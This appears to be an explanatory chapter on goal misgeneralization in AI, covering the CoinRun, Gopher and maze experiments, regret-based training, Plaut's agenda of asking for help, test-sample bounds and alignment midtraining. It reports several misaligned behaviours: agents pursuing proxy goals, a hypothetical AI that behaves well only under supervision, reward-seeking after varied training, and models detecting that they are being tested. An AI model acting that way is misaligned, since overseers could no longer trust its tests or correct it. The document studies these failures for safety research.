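Even in such a simple game, it is hard to say which goal the agent learned. One part of its network chooses moves, and another part, the critic, estimates future reward to help train the first. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Koch and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent's moves therefore fitted the goal of going right, rather than the goal of reaching the wall that the critic's estimates suggested.

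CoinRun is a robustness problem under the 2017 rule. The designers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it for doing that, so the visible and hidden scores were identical. An agent that exploits a faulty reward, like the boat, earns a lot of it, but the CoinRun agent missed out on reward in the test. Because the rule depends only on whether the reward is correct, it puts this agent in the same category as the agents that ran into the lava, even though only the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal. The original training could not have corrected the problem, because going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned exactly the same reward.

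Koch and colleagues acknowledged that the agent had no way of knowing which of the two its designers wanted, and considered this ambiguity central to the problem. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star. It almost always went to the star. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the outcome depended on which pattern the network learned more readily. Real tasks probably contain many such ambiguities that no designer has noticed.

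### Goal misgeneralization outside games

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asks for each unknown before answering. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered only after the user replied.

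The examples were consistent with two goals: asking for missing values, and asking at least one question before answering. Gopher's behaviour fitted the second, although the prompt also told it to give the answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal and its behaviour fits some other goal. Gopher could still do the arithmetic, so its redundant question meets this definition. The failure is harmless, but it shows that goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning or a game.

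Another experiment by Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, often by following a guide that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the guide with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could see that it was losing them. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but following the bad guide scored far below zero. This supports Mikulik's claim that an agent with the wrong goal can do worse because it has kept its capabilities.

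Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that never stopped learning. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, and trees grew back faster when more of them were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. Continued training can correct a goal, but only if the agent has not already done something irreversible.

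Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. They suggested measuring the frequency by varying features that stay fixed in training and counting how many cause the failure.

### Searching for revealing levels

Placing the coin randomly helped in CoinRun because Koch and colleagues already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues thought it would be hard to anticipate every kind of variety that matters for a system in the real world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead studied training methods that search for levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

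In the main example used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of 1,000, and each maze is worth at most one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average. Training rarely finds the best possible behaviour, and if it stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce this mouse. They proved more generally that ordinary training, which maximises the average score, can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when the levels that would reveal the mistake are rare enough. They didn't prove how likely this is.

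Their alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, where

regret = best possible score − agent's score.

A second program, the adversary, finds levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The average loss on the training mazes can then rise from 0.001 to 1, and the mouse can reduce it only by learning to find the cheese. An adversary that looked for low scores might choose mazes where the cheese is impossible to reach. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids those mazes, because no mouse could do better in them and the regret is therefore zero.

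Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimizing an agent's worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. If the agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum, its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible for any mix of the available levels, so developers don't need to know which mix it will encounter in use.

The experiments used three maze games. With ordinary training, the agent needed about 10% of levels to be revealing to learn the intended goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest method also edits difficult levels to create similar ones, and it uses the best possible score for each level. It performed well in all three games at every non-zero percentage tested, down to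 one revealing level in 100,000.

That result depends on knowing the best possible score for each maze, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate exactly but which is impractical to calculate for most real tasks. A more realistic method estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. This worked less well, especially in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the revealing ones. The mouse rarely achieved a high score on a revealing level by chance, so the adversary underestimated the mouse's regret there. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

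The adversary also needs access to revealing levels. The original CoinRun training had none, so replaying the most difficult levels would not have helped. Editing levels can solve this problem if the edits can move the coin. In the cheese game, editing prevented the failure even when none of the original training levels were revealing, as long as the edits could create ones that were. Developers therefore have to build a simulator in which the coin's position can change, but they don't have to know that its position matters.

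Finally, the reward has to be correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that it was, but warned that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. The adversary could then make matters worse by concentrating training on the levels where the reward is wrong. In the 2017 paper's terms, developers would have replaced a robustness problem with a specification problem.

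## Alignment as a question of generalization

The CoinRun agent had clearly kept its skills and learned the wrong goal. By 2021 alignment researchers disagreed about whether the distinction between skills and goals was clear enough to define the whole alignment problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and others, asked whether a trained system's internal goal matches its training objective. Rohin Shah, who led the work on *Goal Misgeneralization*, asked whether the system behaves well in training and at least acceptably everywhere else.

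Part of the dispute was over the term "inner alignment failure". Some researchers used it for any case in which a competent system pursues the wrong goal, while others kept it for systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. The CoinRun agent fits the broader definition, but its behavior is not evidence that it was doing this kind of search.

### Goals or behaviour

Hubinger's approach divides alignment into two tasks. Outer alignment means writing a training objective that would encourage good behaviour in every situation the system could meet. Inner alignment means making sure the system adopts this objective as its own. The best argument for the approach is that a planning system will do things nobody saw it do in training, and its goal is the best guide to what it will do. If researchers could look inside the cleaning robot and find the goal "throw away everything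 on the floor", they would know about the danger to people's bags before anyone moved the robot to an office.

The approach is hard to apply when researchers can observe only behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its actions. If a researcher applies it to the agent that ran into the lava, and assumes that agents always do what best serves their goals, they will infer that the agent wanted to be in the lava. Under that assumption, every failure comes from a wrong goal and none from a lack of skill. A researcher who allows for mistakes needs a rule for distinguishing them from strange preferences, and the behaviour doesn't provide one.

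Any limited number of observations of a system's behavior will fit many goals, as the CoinRun training did, so collecting more of them doesn't identify the system's goal. If researchers somehow knew what the system would do in every possible situation, they would already know whether it was safe and wouldn't need to infer its goal.

Shah's approach places a weaker requirement on the training objective, which only has to encourage the right behaviour in training. The score it would give to behaviour in other situations doesn't affect the system that training produces. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the far right during training. The approach also covers systems with no clear goal, since a collection of habits that worked in training may produce competent but harmful behaviour in a new environment.

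Shah and colleagues still needed to distinguish skill from goals. They placed failures on a spectrum from incompetent to competent, without a sharp boundary, and like Hubinger, they worried most about the competent end. To answer Hubinger's question, researchers look for goals inside the network, while to answer Shah's, they test behaviour in new situations. Testing is easier to start on, but a system that behaves well only while people are watching could pass every test.

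### Expecting the unfamiliar

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut builds a research agenda on the behavioural view. Plaut assumes that developers would not deploy a system they had seen doing harm in training, so if the system does harm in use, the likely cause is a difference between training and use. Plaut thinks many safety failures fit this description, from X-ray classifiers that do worse at a new hospital to chatbots that give in to cleverly worded requests.

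The agenda even covers a system that pretends to be aligned. Suppose an AI behaves well under supervision but breaks the law when unsupervised. A researcher who thinks in terms of goals would say it was misaligned all along. Plaut says its good behaviour did not generalize from supervised to unsupervised situations, a claim people can test without knowing what the system "really" wants. Plaut does not reject talk of goals, and accepts that trying to be safe and failing is different from not trying.

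A developer can't train a system on every situation, because the world is too varied and keeps changing. The developer also can't simply require the system to generalize correctly. Plaut imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter with only mugs and ingredients on it. When the robot is put to use, there is a vase in the way. Its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or unimportant, so it needs information from somewhere else. A person could watch it all the time, but that becomes impractical with many robots, and the person may react too slowly.

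Plaut therefore wants the system to detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, request help, and do something safe until help arrives. This is close to the 2016 paper's aim of a system that can detect when it is performing badly. The approach assumes a cooperative system, since one with bad intentions could hide its uncertainty. Plaut responds that developers should build in caution during training by making the system uncertain about its true objective, which gives it a reason to request help.

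### Does this explain too much?

Deployment always differs from training in some way, even if only in the date. A critic could therefore say that the argument counts every failure in deployment as distributional shift by definition, so calling a failure distributional shift would not help explain it.

Plaut names some failures that distributional shift does not explain. Some already occurred in training, but developers missed them because they were rare, or noticed them and accepted the risk. Several agents can cause harm together even though each behaves safely by itself. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to shift. The boat that went back and forth over one arrow is another clear exception, because it earned its reward for doing so in training.

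The cleaning robot makes more mistakes overall when factory jobs become more common, even though it gets no worse at them. This is distributional shift as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the term, but by Plaut's first exception it is not misgeneralization, because the robot made the same mistakes before.

Rare events blur the line further. Suppose a driverless car mishandles a scene that occurs once in a billion miles. The failure falls inside the agenda if the scene never came up in training, but outside it if the scene did come up and nobody noticed the mistake, even though the car and the crash could be the same in both cases. With language models, outsiders often can't check which case applies, because developers seldom publish the training data.

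The objection is wrong about the definition, but it points to a weakness. Calling a failure a distributional shift after it has happened doesn't help, so the agenda is useful only if a system can recognise the relevant differences before it acts.

### Agents that ask for help

Plaut and collaborators tried this in CoinRun. They let the agent hand control to a competent mentor for the rest of a level, and compared rules for when it should do so. Several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing at random, at the start of a level, whether to hand over control. A small yellow coin in a new place may be too subtle a change for methods developed mostly for image classification.

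Two simpler rules did best, though only moderately well. One was to ask for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule helps because an agent that misses the coin keeps playing, so it gets more chances to ask. With a 1% probability per step, the agent will have asked in about 26% of levels that last 30 steps, but in about 63% of those that last 100. This works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If pursuing the wrong goal did damage, help would often come too late.

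Language models give some grounds for optimism. Plaut and collaborators gave 15 models five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer. Models tuned for chat were badly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. But the probabilities still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they did so better in more capable models. A developer could therefore use a low probability as a warning without treating it as the actual chance that the answer is right.

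In another experiment, the researchers told 12 models that they could quit a task, and tested them on 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools. Precise instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The researchers had not yet compared this with a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the improvement may have come from the mention of safety rather than the option to quit.

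The theoretical part of the agenda explains why an agent can't always learn from its own mistakes. If one action leads to reward forever and another to none, an agent that has to try one to find out may already have lost all future reward. Plaut and collaborators proved that the agent can avoid this problem by asking a mentor for help. Over time, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun detectors suggest how hard it is to measure similarity, since two levels can look almost identical but differ in the one respect that matters.

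### Testing requirements that the system has not seen

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, formalize the behavioural view. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends the standard theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which studies how many examples a learner needs. They ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet requirements it has not seen.

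Each requirement consists of a way to measure loss, a distribution of situations to measure it in, and a threshold that the average loss should not exceed. For a driverless car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to keep the collision rate low in hazardous scenes. If all the losses were combined into a single average, a car could make up for handling rare hazards worse by imitating human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads. Separate thresholds prevent this, because lowering a loss that is already below its threshold does not offset a loss that is above another.

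Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put all losses and thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. A violation is the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. They define

misalignment gap = average squared violation over all requirements − average squared violation over the training requirements.

Their simple method estimates each average by drawing N requirements and testing the model on k fresh examples of each. To get the gap right to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing to do so, it is enough to take

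N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, N is 800 × ln 80, or 3,506, and k is 10. The developer therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples, half of them from the training requirements.

The error of 0.1 is the sum of four equal parts. Each of the two averages can be off by 0.025 because of which requirements the developer happens to draw, and by another 0.025 because each requirement is tested on only ten examples. Drawing more requirements doesn't reduce the second part. For example, if a requirement allows a model to fail half the time and the model fails exactly that often, its true violation is zero. But in ten trials it will sometimes fail six or seven times, and the measured squared violation will average 0.0125.

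An error of 0.1 also allows large violations. A model that meets every training requirement and has an estimated gap of zero could still exceed the threshold of every requirement outside training by 0.3, since 0.3² is 0.09. Where a requirement allows collisions in 5% of hazardous scenes, the car might have them in 35%. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. A more elaborate method needs far fewer examples as the error shrinks, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved that no method can avoid the rapid growth in the number of requirements in the worst case.

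A developer who only wants a pass or a fail needs far fewer examples. By another of their theorems, 60 requirements with 35 examples each (2,100 examples in total) are enough to guarantee that if a model misses more than 10% of all requirements by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. However, a model that only just meets its thresholds may fail through bad luck.

All these guarantees assume that future requirements come from the same population as the ones the developer sampled. If the population consists of factory hazards, the developer learns nothing about dogs from 3,506 successful tests. Requirements can shift in the same way the 2016 paper described for inputs, and in either case the developer has no sample from the missing part. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that everything depends on the chosen population. They suggest that an AI agent could generate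 requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

The theory is also much stronger on testing than on training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show how to meet all the training requirements by training a series of models and choosing one at random each time. Each round of training puts more weight on whatever earlier models did badly. They assume that one model could meet every requirement with some margin, and that each round of training is close to optimal. For 100 requirements, with a margin of 0.1 left after training errors and a failure probability of 0.05, their bound gives 24,355 rounds. How many training requirements a model needs before it will meet unseen ones remains an open question.

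### Explaining the motive in advance

Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training showed which of two goals its designers wanted. With a language model, developers could try describing the intended goal in text. In alignment midtraining, they train a model on documents about the intended rules or motives before training it on examples of the behaviour. They hope the model will then learn those rules or motives from the examples and apply them in new situations.

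Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of two kinds of clerk. One kind follows a charter that favours qualified crews with the least work that year, and the other maximises profit by hiring the cheapest crew. After some general training in following instructions, the model was trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

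They then tested it on cases where the motives led to different choices. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The documents worked well until the examples contradicted them. Only the 164 unambiguous demonstrations contained information about which motive was right, which helps explain the reversal. Koch and colleagues had found something similar in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels prevented most of the goal failures. A few revealing examples can correct a model, but apparently they can corrupt it just as easily if they are mistaken.

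In conversation, the two models trained on the charter recalled its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to express a preference for rules over profit. One of them usually hired the cheapest crew, but asking the models about their motives would not have revealed which one.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can substitute for missing examples. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, rose from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone apply them. This case matters most for behaviour that developers can't demonstrate.

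The effect also depended on the training method. With a third model, the documents increased charter choices by 34% when the model learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, in a simple invented setting. In a second setting, a made-up version of Python, fine-tuning made models less likely to follow rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. Baines and colleagues used publicly known methods and expect the leading companies to have better ones. Their results are good evidence that documents can't be relied on to make up for faulty or incomplete examples, but weaker evidence about how often documents fail to do so in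 the companies' own training.

### What varied training may encourage

More varied training is the usual way to stop a system from learning a proxy. Moving the coin around during training, for example, rules out the goal "go right". But varied training can't rule out the goal "do whatever earns reward", because an agent with that goal behaves correctly in every training environment where the reward is correct.

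In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that training puts on each trait. They tested it on different training pipelines and models. They aim to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

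An earlier analysis, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. As a simplified example of why it might, suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes in one environment. Training can reinforce a habit up to 10,000 times even if it works only in that environment. If the episodes are divided equally among 100 environments, training can reinforce each such habit at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works in all of them, such as reward-seeking, up to 10,000 times. The general strategy has this advantage only if practising it in one environment strengthens it in the others.

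In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominate by the end, even when it was very unlikely at the start. The model can't establish how often this happens in practice, but it gives developers a reason to look for reward-seeking after varied training. It also gives them a reason not to treat good results across many environments as proof that a system has learned what they wanted, since the system might behave differently once it could earn approval without doing the work.

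### Robustness among the priorities of 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its four main areas are risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and the resilience of society. Robustness, one of the four areas in 2021, is no longer a separate area.

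The second area, on development, follows the order in which engineers specify what a system is for, design and build it, and verify that it works as specified. The design stage includes defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and verification includes attacking groups of agents to find their weaknesses.

Casper and Mindermann place other parts of the old problem under different headings. The gap between an agent's reliability in tests and in the real world falls under risk assessment, while monitoring and intervention during use fall under control. Risk assessment also includes the search for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. For such a model, the test itself is a distributional shift, which the model may detect better than the people running the test.
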